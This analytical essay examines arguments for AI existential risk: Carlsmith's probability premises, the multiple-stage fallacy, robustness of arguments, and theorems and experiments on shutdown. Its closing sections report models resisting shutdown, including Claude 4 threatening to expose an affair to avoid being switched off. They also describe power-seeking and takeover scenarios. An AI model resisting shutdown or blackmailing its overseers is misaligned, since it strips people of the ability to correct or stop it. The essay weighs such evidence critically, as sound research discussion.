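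Each kind of behaviour is evidence for a different stage of the argument:

| What an agent does | The claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Finishes a long task despite setbacks | It wants things in Soares's sense |
| Cheats on the user's test | Its target differs from the intended one |
| Keeps working after its user cancels the task | It treats human intervention as an obstacle |
| Steers unrelated tasks toward the same unrequested outcome | It has a goal that persists across tasks |

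Good behaviour is harder to interpret. MIRI argues that a superintelligence with bad goals would behave well until it had a chance to seize power, so a well-behaved agent might be harmless or might be waiting. That is a reasonable prediction about a very capable schemer, but if it is right, tests in which the agent has no real chance of taking over can't distinguish a harmless agent from a waiting one. A defender who rejects such tests should say what other evidence would count against the argument, such as a record of the agent's reasoning, or its behaviour when it is too weak to plan a deception. Otherwise the defender is treating bad behaviour as confirmation without ever letting good behaviour count against the argument.

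## Splitting the argument into premises with probabilities

A defender who says what evidence would count against each stage of an argument can also say how likely each stage is. Conjunctive decomposition means splitting an argument into premises that must all hold, and giving each one a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. For three premises, the probability that all of them hold is

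P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Suppose the flood engineer thinks there is a 90% chance that the snow is deep, a 50% chance that deep snow will melt quickly, and a 40% chance that the levee will fail if deep snow melts quickly. The probability of a flood is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 18%. Her 40% applies only to years when deep snow melts quickly, so it can be true even if the levee holds in almost every ordinary year.

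Someone who argues this way can answer a motte-and-bailey charge well. If the engineer writes "18%" in her report and says "the town will flood" on the radio, anyone can compare the two. If a sceptic persuades her that deep snow is only 80% likely, her total should fall to 16%, and if it doesn't, she has to say which other number went up. Readers can also see from the numbers which premise matters most. Even if she were certain of deep snow, the total would rise only to 20%, so the meeting should probably move on to the levee.

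### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith used this method in his 2021 report. His premises are about what he calls APS systems. These are better than the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They make plans, and they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. In plain words, he asked how likely it was that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
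2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
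6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each figure after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true. Multiplying the figures gives 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 5%. Carlsmith said he would add a percentage point or two for disasters that did not fit the premises exactly. He also warned that the result was unstable. It ranged from about 1% to 40% when he used low and high figures for each premise, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

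In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10% without publishing new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones had changed. He had told Soares he was considering raising premise 5, because a world that has already suffered a trillion dollars of damage from AI may be close to losing control altogether. Premise 5 would have had to rise from 40% to about 78% to bring the total to 10% on its own.

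These figures are old, and the one for premise 1 is probably the most outdated. Treating premise 1 as certain and leaving the other figures unchanged gives an overall probability of about 8%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith wrote that the technology AI companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. That estimate has no deadline and isn't split into premises, so it is hard to compare with the earlier ones.

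Carlsmith thought premises 3 and 5 were more likely to be false than true, even given the premises before them. He estimated the risk at 5% and called it "disturbingly substantive". A critic who reports him as claiming that AI *will* disempower humanity misrepresents that estimate as a prediction.

### Finding the disagreement

Other people have since assigned probabilities to the same six premises. Soares gave rough figures in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). The forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, about the premises. Carlsmith reported their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

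| Premise, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith, 2021 | Soares, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
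| Product | 5% | 69% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters' figures imply a 42% chance that the first three premises all hold, compared with 21% for Carlsmith's. Their overall estimate is still lower than his because they were more doubtful about the last three, especially premise 5, for which Soares's figure is 19 times theirs.

Soares and Carlsmith had already argued about that part of the chain. Soares doubted that AI would cause a trillion dollars of damage without going on to kill everyone, because he thought few systems would be powerful enough to do that much damage but too weak to kill everyone. He also expected people to waste any warning they got. He wrote that Covid was a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and he was willing to bet that governments would still not stop risky research on viruses. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong public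 reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents such as Three Mile Island. He could easily imagine research bans and threats to bomb large computing centres if a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it.

Carlsmith did not move far toward the superforecasters' figures, though he became somewhat more sceptical of his own. He was least inclined to defer to them on premise 6, because he thought it was largely a question of ethics.

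Rohin Shah assigned his own probabilities to the premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he first got 3%, then decided his probability for premise 4 was too low and moved to about 4%, so readers can see exactly what he changed.

### Equivocation inside the numbers

Putting a number on a claim does not fix its meaning. Take an invented argument with three premises:

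- AI systems will be somewhat misaligned: 0.9.
- They will be misaligned to a catastrophic degree, given that they are somewhat misaligned: 0.2.
- They will disempower humanity, given that they are misaligned to a catastrophic degree: 0.4.

The product is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.072, or about 7%. Suppose the speaker skips the middle premise and says that AI systems will very probably be misaligned, and that misaligned systems have a 40% chance of disempowering humanity. That gives 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, five times as much. The word "misaligned" has changed meaning, because the 0.9 includes systems with trivial faults and the 0.4 was an estimate for systems with catastrophic faults. A listener who checks only the arithmetic will miss this, because the arithmetic is correct.

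Leaving out the middle premise is fine if the speaker adjusts the last number. If only catastrophically misaligned systems can disempower humanity, the chance that somewhat misaligned ones will do so is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and 0.9 × 0.08 is again 0.072. Carlsmith made this kind of adjustment in an appendix, where he cut his argument to three premises. He lowered the figure for the difficulty of alignment from 40% to 35% because it was no longer conditional on strong incentives to build the systems. His full argument also gives each degree of failure its own premise. Premise 3 covers any unintended power-seeking, premise 4 requires a trillion dollars of damage, and premise 5 requires nearly everyone to lose power.

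Different people can also assign probabilities to different claims. Soares said he was not using Carlsmith's definition of an APS system, but his own idea of "AI systems worth worrying about", which could reason deeply enough to develop things like nanotechnology. He expected this to make little difference, but later noted that it might have moved some of the disagreement from one premise to another. His 95% for premise 5 is partly an estimate about more frightening systems than the ones Carlsmith had in mind.

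The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40% chance of AGI by then. Carlsmith pointed out that the figures are technically compatible because the definitions differ, though he wasn't sure they differ enough to explain such a large gap. Someone who treated the terms as interchangeable and quoted 80% as the chance of AGI would double the superforecasters' actual estimate.

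### Premises without their conditions

In his 2026 paper, Thorstad lists Carlsmith's six premises and says in a footnote that he treats them as unconditional claims. This doesn't affect the argument's validity, because anyone who accepts all six is committed to the conclusion, whether or not the premises are conditional.

Making each premise conditional on the earlier ones changes what someone has to believe to reject it. Someone who is sure that nobody will build APS systems by 2070 can agree with Carlsmith that if such systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage, they might well go on to disempower humanity. But the same person has to reject the flat claim that the problem *will* grow into the disempowerment of humanity. On Carlsmith's figures, disempowerment has a 40% chance if premises 1 to 4 hold, and about a 5% chance overall if it can happen only when they hold.

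Confusing conditional and unconditional probabilities can cause large errors in either direction. Multiplying the six unconditional probabilities counts the doubts about premise 1 six times and gives about one chance in 38,000. Reporting that Carlsmith saw a 65% chance of AI causing a trillion dollars of damage leaves out the condition that the earlier premises are true. His unconditional figure was about 14%.

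Thorstad does neither of these things, because he gives no probabilities. But he introduces the list as what Carlsmith "holds", and this matters more than the missing conditions. Thorstad objects that the leading arguments do not establish catastrophic power-seeking, but Carlsmith's 5% does not require them to. To lower that figure, a critic has to give reasons for a lower probability on premise 3, 4 or 5, and Thorstad's doubts about extreme misalignment might well supply some. If a premise has a probability of 40%, showing only that it is unproven does not lower that probability.

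The short wording also makes premise 3 look easier to satisfy than it is. Thorstad's AI that values green tea slightly too much would be misaligned in the ordinary sense, but it would not count under Carlsmith's full premise unless it sought power in unintended ways. Carlsmith is partly responsible, because the summary at the front of his report uses the short wording too.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

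Yudkowsky thinks people who split a claim into many stages tend to give it much too low a probability, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), the blogger Jeff Kaufman quotes Yudkowsky's reasons. When people estimate the probability of a later stage, they forget to assume that the earlier stages happened, or they don't adjust their estimate enough for that assumption. They overlook other ways of reaching the same result. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages will make anything look unlikely, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add more stages.

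Yudkowsky's main example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who had listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Yudkowsky suspected that when Silver thought about the later stages, he was still imagining the Trump he expected to fail. A Trump who had won everything up to March would have been a stronger candidate than Silver believed, and so more likely to win in April.

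An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI. In a careless world, each of three steps toward disaster has a 90% chance of happening, and in a careful world each has a 10% chance. Before anything happens, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But if the first step happens, we are probably in the careless world, and the chance of the second rises to 82%. If that happens too, the chance of the third is 89%. The correct product is 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, or about 36%. Multiplying is the right method in both cases, and the error is in using 50% for the second and third steps instead of 82% and 89%.

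Yudkowsky's other example was a post by Kaufman about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Yudkowsky called it "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, as he had explained in a footnote, and that he knew of no other promising route from freezing to revival. Before building the model, he had chosen a probability that would persuade him to sign up, and he had hoped to reach it.

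Kaufman agreed that it is hard to imagine several surprises in a row and update fully on them, but he thought two bad examples were weak evidence against the method in general. Businesses routinely use it to estimate how many people who see an advertisement will buy something, by estimating the share who get through each step and multiplying. Kaufman said this works much better than guessing the final number directly. It is a fair defence, but a business can check its estimates against thousands of customers, and there is no comparable record of AI transitions.

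### Soares's criticism of the 5%

Soares thought the fallacy accounted for much of Carlsmith's result. He argued that people trying to sound uncertain about each of *n* steps will give each about 50% and end up near 1 in 2<sup>*n*</sup>. This gives about 1.5% for the six premises of the main argument and 12.5% for the three in the appendix, and Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two. Soares's own figures for the three-premise version came to 77%. He then did the six-premise version quickly and got 69%, and he took the difference as a sign that he had made the same mistake.

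Carlsmith had expected this objection. His three-premise version gives 65% × 35% × 20%, again about 5%, so halving the number of premises made almost no difference. This is weak evidence, since he was used to thinking in six premises and had deliberately made the versions agree. The superforecasters' results are a little more informative. Their direct estimate of the whole risk was 1%, five times the product of their figures for the premises. The fallacy would produce a gap in that direction. But each figure is a median, and the person in the middle on one premise may not be in the middle on the next, so the product may not match what any one forecaster believes.

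In their exchange, Carlsmith said that some claims do require many things to happen. If someone predicts that next New Year's Day you will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, it is right to multiply the probabilities. The skill lies in splitting an argument into the distinct premises it actually has. He thought the case for AI catastrophe had at least two or three, because AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it. If some hidden factor links the premises, he thought it should become a premise itself. In the Trump case, one would ask directly how likely it was that Trump was a very effective campaigner. For AI, Carlsmith's candidates for such a factor included a very rapid increase in capabilities and general incompetence among governments and institutions. He saw no such link between how soon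 AI arrives and how hard it is to align.

Soares also objected to which side of the argument Carlsmith had split. Carlsmith had restated his premises in positive form, so that humanity survives if *any* of several things goes right. Soares pointed out that this favours survival in the same way as before, and suggested an argument in which humanity survives only if *everything* on a list goes right:

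- people have at least 20 years to prepare;
- alignment is fairly easy;
- AI researchers take it seriously and handle it competently.

With middling figures of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. (Soares said these were not his real numbers.) *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* similarly objects that Carlsmith asks how to avoid a catastrophe, when he should ask how to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

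Carlsmith found the comparison helpful but did not accept the list. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. So the list needs a further premise, that survival requires all three. Carlsmith thought the probability of that premise was clearly below 100%.

This reply seems right, and the same test applies to his own list. Multiplying the chances of several events gives the chance that they all happen, which equals the chance of catastrophe only if catastrophe cannot happen any other way. Carlsmith accepts that it can, so he describes his estimate as a lower bound. Soares's argument about bias is a reason to distrust a 5% estimate reached by multiplying middling numbers, but it does not support 77%. He needs his other arguments, about alignment and warning shots, to support that figure.

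### Several routes to disaster

If there are two routes to a catastrophe, the probability that at least one leads there is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The subtraction avoids double-counting the cases in which both happen. As a check, Kaufman says that someone who sees a 50% chance of war with Russia and a 50% chance of war with China should see more than a 50% chance of war, unless the two wars could only happen together.

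Carlsmith names several ways AI could take over even if one of his premises were false. Scientists might build APS systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives. People might accidentally put a dangerous system into use, even though it does not look attractive. A system that does not meet his definition might also seek power. Soares thought accidental use was the most important of these. Carlsmith doubted that such scenarios accounted for anything close to half of the risk, because nearly every story about AI taking over depends on most of his premises.

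We can use the curiosity route to show how much a new route adds. Carlsmith's figures give a 65% chance that APS systems are feasible and, if they are, a 20% chance that incentives to build them are weak. If curious scientists would build them anyway 30% of the time (an invented figure), and premises 3 to 6 keep their probabilities, this route adds 0.65 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 0.4%. The total rises from about 5.1% to 5.5%.

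This is a legitimate answer to a critic who says that nobody will have strong incentives to build such systems, because the new route does not need those incentives. But it doesn't answer a critic who says that people would contain a rogue AI long before it disempowered everyone, because the new route also depends on premise 5. If the critic is right to put that premise at 5%, both routes become an eighth as likely, and the total falls to about 0.7%. A defender who responded by listing more ways someone might build the AI would seem to be adding evidence without addressing the objection. So when a critic attacks a premise, the defender should cross out every route that depends on it and count what is left.

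*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that a long list of routes to an event can make it look too likely, just as a long list of premises can make it look too unlikely. If ten independent routes to disaster each have a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. But someone who thinks 1% sounds overconfident, and gives each route 5% to be safe, will get about 40%.

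A defender can also switch routes mid-argument. Suppose they put the risk at 5%, with four of those percentage points coming from one route. A critic shows that this route is impossible, and the defender replies that there are others. That is true, but the defender's estimate should now be about 1%. If it is still 5%, the defender is treating the remaining routes as five times as likely as before, and the critic can ask why. A defender who drops each route as it fails but keeps the same total is protecting that total much as a motte protects a bailey.

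Routes that nobody has thought of are the hardest to deal with. When Soares and Carlsmith discussed how an AI might seize power, Carlsmith said that the stories became harder to tell without nanotechnology, biotechnology or unlimited hacking, but that "things we can't think of right now" was also a large category, and plausibly the biggest. Including this category is reasonable, since a very capable system might well find methods that people have missed. But critics can't refute a method that nobody has described, so the defender should assign the category a probability at the start and not raise it whenever a known method fails. Sceptics have the same problem. The first version of Kaufman's cryonics model included so many "other" ways for the plan to fail that together they gave it a 75% chance of failing for reasons he had not named.

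## Reaching the same conclusion from different starting points

Besides describing several ways a catastrophe might happen, a defender can offer several arguments for one claim, each with its own assumptions, and say that the claim survives even if a critic refutes one of the arguments. For example, if AI systems turn out not to maximize expected utility, the defender may answer that systems that merely plan would seek power too. A conclusion is robust across framings if it follows from several different sets of assumptions. But to a critic who has just refuted the argument about utility, the defender may seem to be switching arguments to avoid conceding.

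### When agreement counts as evidence

Biologists have a similar problem with models they know to be false. A model of predators and prey may assume that the prey can't hide, or that predators never get full. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, suggested studying the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share a biological assumption. If they all give a similar result, that result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". In one such result, a poison that kills both predators and prey will, other things equal, leave more prey and fewer predators. Modellers have derived this both from equations for whole populations and from simulations of individual animals.

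In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), the philosopher Wimsatt extended the idea from models to measurements and other methods. If each of *n* methods has a probability *p* of misleading us, and they fail independently, the probability that they all mislead us is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. For three methods with a 20% chance of failure each, that is 0.2<sup>3</sup>, or 0.8%. But if all three fail for the same reason, the probability is still 20%. Wimsatt warned that people who assume independence without good evidence may find only "illusory robustness".

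Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober thought this was a serious problem for Levins. Rival models of the same thing can't be logically independent, because if one is true the others are false. They also share assumptions, so their agreement may come from those assumptions rather than from the world. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, give the example of a model of segregated neighbourhoods in which people can see a certain distance around them. Even if a result holds for every distance, it applies to a real city only if one of these versions of the model describes the city correctly. In *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993), Levins objected to judging a living scientific practice by formal definitions and repeated that an inference is more reliable when several models support it, but this does not address the possibility that the models share a mistake.

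Later defenders claimed only that varying a model checks whether its result depends on a particular doubtful assumption, and they held that the assumptions that stay the same need their own evidence. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* adds that each successful check can raise confidence a little, but that high confidence requires showing that every false assumption is independent. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, argue that lines of evidence can depend on different materials and theories and still lack the kind of independence that a robustness argument needs.

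Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, gives a better account of why the variety is useful. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. To test whether their unusual shape was the cause, he tried pollen from other plants, and it jiggled too. He then tried powdered minerals, which also jiggled, and this ruled out a life force as the cause. The experiments were very similar, but each new one was useful because it ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, sees limits to this account when scientists vary models instead of experiments, and most arguments about future AI are more like models.

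The number of arguments for AI risk therefore matters less to a critic than whether any of them works without the assumption the critic doubts.

### Three arguments or one

Suppose, in an invented example, that you give a hypothesis a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. You then come across an argument for it, and you think such an argument is three times as likely to be available if the hypothesis is true. This triples the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. Two more arguments of the same strength, each independent of the others, triple the odds twice more:

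1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/9 = 3/1, which is 75%.

If the three are really one argument in different words, the second and third add nothing, and you should stay at 25%.

Many real cases lie in between. Suppose the three arguments are separate except for one shared assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true. If it is false, none of them supports the conclusion. If the arguments give you no reason to change that 50%, your estimate should be about 43%, halfway between 75% (if the assumption is true) and 10% (if it is false). A hundred more arguments with the same assumption could never raise your estimate above 55%.

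The coherence theorems about preferences all assume completeness. Some defenders of coherence arguments describe the theorems as spotlights that shine on the same structure from different angles, and the theorems do differ in other ways. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes probabilities as given, while Savage's derives them from the agent's preferences, so someone who objects to taking them as given can turn to Savage. But someone who shares Thornley's doubts about completeness can reasonably be as doubtful after reading all the theorems about preferences as after reading one.

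### Yudkowsky's request

In 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky held a series of written conversations about how hard it would be to align advanced AI. In a note at the top of the transcript, Yudkowsky asked readers not to summarize it by calling any one point his "MAIN idea" or "PRIMARY argument". He explained that people get stuck on different points and that he argues about whatever the other person is stuck on. People used to get stuck on the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence, or whether superintelligence was possible at all, but by 2021 most of the people he had in mind were stuck on something else. He suggested replacing "Eliezer's primary argument against this is" with "Eliezer tried the counterargument that", which reports what he said without guessing at what he thinks.

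A critic who knew only Yudkowsky's arguments about instrumental convergence could easily conclude that his whole case rested on it, and then accuse him of changing his story when he talked about something else.

Answering many people's doubts is different from having many independent arguments. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence are usually premises of a single argument, so a failure of either one weakens it. A critic can check whether a point is a premise or a separate argument by asking what Yudkowsky would conclude if it were false. If he would conclude the same thing, he should be able to give an argument that doesn't use that point.

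### Ngo's challenge to the abstractions

In the second conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how far to trust an abstract picture of intelligence. Ngo's example was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly improves its own design and gets better at improving it each time. He thought Yudkowsky's early writing had focused too much on this. Deep learning then produced powerful systems without it, largely by using far more computing power. Ngo suspected that "consequentialism", Yudkowsky's idea that capable minds work by finding paths to outcomes, might also be a powerful abstraction that mattered less in practice than Yudkowsky expected.

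Yudkowsky replied that his argument had not been wrong about self-improvement, but that other things had happened first. He compared this to a company whose plans for serving a million users may have been good, but which failed because it couldn't hire enough programmers to build the product. He also said he had never claimed that self-improvement was how AI would reach human-level generality, only that it would take AI much further afterwards.

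Ngo answered that anyone who uses an abstraction to make a prediction also assumes that nothing else will break it or make it much less relevant. If that assumption fails, an argument that is correct about the abstraction is still wrong as an argument about the future. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that people should learn to state such assumptions explicitly.

Several framings depend on the bridge premise Ngo identified. Another surprise as big as deep learning might make both utility maximization and consequentialist planning poor guides to how advanced AI behaves, so their agreement doesn't make the conclusion any safer from such a surprise.

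Yudkowsky accepted that there might be another revolution before AI reached human-level generality, but objected to expecting a particular benefit from it. He compared this to hoping to win the lottery because the first ball matched. He put the chance of a "miracle" saving humanity at less than 10%, largely because people seemed unprepared to take advantage of one. Yudkowsky is right that a surprise need not be pleasant, but Ngo's argument didn't require a pleasant one. Ngo was arguing for less confidence in a prediction based on one abstraction, and a surprise can justify that whether it makes AI safer or more dangerous.

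### Can the argument do without utility maximization?

On LessWrong, someone who planned to work on AI safety asked why people still treated the expected utility maximizer as the standard example of a dangerous AI. Humans pursue goals without being maximizers, and the questioner knew of no training method that reliably produces one. The questioner thought the case for worry didn't need maximizers anyway, and listed other grounds for it:

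- Survival and resources are useful to any system that pursues goals.
- Competition may favour systems that seek power.
- A world with many powerful AI systems may settle into a bad state that nobody can leave.
- AI may gradually outcompete humans.

One respondent went further and called expected utility maximization a theoretical mistake. A puzzle from the discussion helps explain why. Somebody tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, they ask you for $50. If it lands heads, they give you $1 million only if they predict that you would have paid on tails. Once you see tails, paying gains you nothing. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $50 = $499,975. The respondent argued that a mind able to rewrite itself would stick to policies like this one, whereas the usual arguments for utility assume that an agent stops caring about heads once it has seen tails.

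Such an agent might violate independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, although the person who gave the answer said only that rational agents *don't have to* have a utility function. Others pointed out that the best-known theories of such agents are stated in terms of expected utility. If the objection works, it is separate from Thornley's, which concerns completeness. A defender who proved that advanced agents will have complete preferences would still have to answer the objection about independence.

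Other people defended the focus on maximizers for practical reasons. One said that goal-directed systems that fall short of maximizing are hard to reason about because nobody has good mathematics for them. Another thought a maximizer might change the least when it examines and modifies itself. Both are good reasons to study maximizers, but neither is much reason to expect that anyone will build one.

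The most useful example was an AI that wants to fill the universe with granite spheres. The questioner had taken it as a typical story about a utility maximizer. A commenter replied that the AI would be just as worrying if it had all the biases of a human, if it had a strange rule against sending certain commands to its motors, or even if it worked on the spheres for only one second in five and spent the other four trying not to be turned off.

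This shows that the danger doesn't depend on perfect consistency. But the commenter changed only some of the assumptions. Every version of the AI still has aims that could conflict with ours, and none has a restriction that protects people. The description of the last version already includes resistance to shutdown, so that version can't help show that a planning system would resist shutdown.

Replacing the maximizer with a system that plans therefore affects some steps more than others:

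| Step | Expected utility maximizer | System that plans |
|---|---|---|
| Power would help with many goals | Needs an argument about goals and situations | The same argument carries over, if the system understands the world well enough |
| The system acts on even a tiny advantage | True by definition | Needs a new argument, because it may settle for a good enough result |
| One goal guides all its tasks | True if a single utility function covers them all | Needs a new argument |
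| It cares about distant outcomes | Needs an argument | Needs an argument |
| Nothing else it values rules out seizing power | Needs an argument | Needs an argument |

The second row matters for cases like Russell's coffee robot, which disables a human to remove a one-in-a-million risk. A planner that ignores such small risks may leave the human alone. Utility maximization never settled the last two rows, since a maximizer can care only about the next five minutes or assign an enormous penalty to harming anyone. A defender who drops the assumption of utility maximization therefore loses less than a critic might think, but still has to argue for those two steps separately.

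Another answer on LessWrong relied heavily on planning. Like Byrnes, this person thought that imitating people would not take an AI far beyond them, and that many of the classic arguments apply to systems that plan. When asked, the person said they would worry less if such systems were unlikely to arise. So this defender's conclusion doesn't depend on utility maximization, though it has less support if AIs don't plan.

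The arguments about competition depend less on any picture of a single agent. If companies replace their staff and managers with AI because it is cheaper, people could lose control even if no system has a lasting goal or seeks power. That argument has its own weak points, such as the assumption that governments and voters would let this happen. It also leads to a somewhat different conclusion. The questioner feared that humans would lose power, but did not expect extinction in the near term. A defender can fairly count gradual replacement as support for "advanced AI could go very badly", but not for "a misaligned AI will seize control and kill everyone".

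### Shutdown in theory

People have argued from both theory and experiment that AI systems would resist being switched off. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) assesses the two kinds of argument separately, asking whether they show that it is hard to build a competent agent that will shut down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe.

The simplest theoretical argument applies instrumental convergence to survival. Thorstad objects, as he did with the bank robbery, that the agent may value other things more than staying switched on, such as respecting people's wishes. The argument also has to cover situations in which the agent is about to cause a catastrophe, which would ruin many goals. For example, an AI whose goal is to run a good hospital would fail if the catastrophe left it without patients.

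Thornley, who denies that coherence theorems exist, has proved a theorem about shutdown. Thorstad's presentation of it lists six assumptions, and completeness is not among them. Suppose an agent prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses its shutdown button to what it expects if somebody does, and has no objection to tampering with the button in itself. Under Thornley's conditions, the agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed. A defender can use the theorem to derive resistance to shutdown without assuming a full expected utility maximizer, which was not possible with the granite spheres.

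Thorstad replies that being asked to stop changes the situation. His dog would like to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. In the same way, an AI that gets an urgent request to stop learns that carrying on may have terrible results, and if it respects human wishes, it will prefer to obey. As Thorstad acknowledges, a defender can answer that the AI would be badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them. The theorem doesn't settle which of them is right, so the argument returns to whether AI systems will have bad goals, and how bad.

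Another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, concerns situations that an agent never faced in training. They assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that would have produced the best behaviour in training. For each goal that favours shutdown, they can construct others that favour staying on, so in suitable situations the agent will probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible. A person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake, even if they have never seen one. He thinks today's AI systems generalize this way too, though imperfectly.

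This theorem builds on Turner's work and uses the same kind of swap between rewards. If you already doubted that we can learn much from shuffled rewards about the goals training produces, you shouldn't be persuaded by a second theorem based on shuffling.

In another case, changing an assumption makes the result disappear. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, trained agents to have no preference between longer and shorter lives. The agents move around a small grid collecting coins, and can press a button that postpones shutdown. In an example Thorstad gives, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. An ordinary agent often learns to press it to collect more coins. Cullen's agents choose at random between the two lengths and then collect as many coins as they can in that time.

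So an agent can be competent, at least in a grid world, without trying to stay switched on. Houkes and colleagues note that a failed robustness check can be more valuable than a successful one, because it identifies the assumption that mattered. Here, that assumption is that the agent prefers longer runs to shorter ones. Thorstad objects that an agent that doesn't care how long it runs will pass up large benefits even when a longer run would be harmless, and that developers may not want to sell a product like that.

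### Shutdown in experiments

Thorstad discusses two sets of experiments. In the first, published in 2025 by Lynch and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional company emails. From these it could work out that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This is one of the blackmail experiments the stadium critic discussed, so the same doubt about the models' instructions applies.

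The second and more comprehensive study, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), tested thirteen models. Each model worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to get the next one. Partway through, it learned that running the command again would start a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

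The researchers then told the models to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when they told it to allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its task, and fell to 2% when they said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Schupbach's account is useful here because these results have at least two explanations. The models might have wanted to keep running, or they might have been trying to finish their maths problems and misunderstood what they should do about the script. A follow-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team helps to separate these explanations. The team told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, by continuing to run the command, and resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when the models learned that the shutdown was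 meant to wipe them out and replace them with a more capable system. If the models had been trying to preserve themselves, that news should have made them resist more, so the follow-up counts against self-preservation, at least for those models and that task.

Thorstad gives several reasons not to infer much about catastrophes from Schlatter's study. It covers a single task in which nobody could get hurt, clearer instructions can remove the effect, and the problem lies largely with one model out of thirteen. The last point is a little overstated because it holds only when the researchers told the models to accept shutdown. Without that instruction, all three of the most capable models usually carried on. A 2% failure rate may also be tolerable in a maths test but not in a system that could do serious damage.

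The experiments don't assume that AI systems maximize anything, so an error in Thornley's proof would not affect their results. They are good evidence that some AI systems will work around a shutdown when the instructions leave room for it. Developers therefore can't assume that a system will stop just because they expect it to.

But neither the theorems nor the experiments show that an agent would ignore people who clearly and urgently asked it to stop before it caused a catastrophe. Combining them doesn't help, because each is evidence for a weaker claim. A more useful experiment would give a system a harmful task in a safe test environment, have its user ask it to stop and explain why, and see what it did. If several unrelated systems carried on, for reasons that did not come from their instructions, that would support the stronger claim without any theorem.

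### Arguments offered together and arguments offered in turn

Someone who gives three arguments at the start lets a critic test each of them. In the invented example, the three arguments together raise the probability of the hypothesis from 10% to 75%. If the critic refutes one, the odds fall from 27/9 to 9/9, so the defender's probability should fall to 50%. A second refutation should lower it to 25%. The defender can point to the remaining arguments without retreating to a motte, because the conclusion is the same and the defender has openly become less confident in it.

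The situation is different if the defender gives only one argument, loses it, and then produces another. The new argument may be good, but it has to support the conclusion alone. It may also be weaker evidence than it looks, because determined people can usually find an argument for what they already believe. Suppose the defender would find a persuasive replacement 90% of the time if the conclusion were true and 80% of the time if it were false. Learning only that a replacement exists should raise a 10% probability that the conclusion is true to about 11%. Anyone who checks the argument and finds that it works has a much better reason to change their mind.

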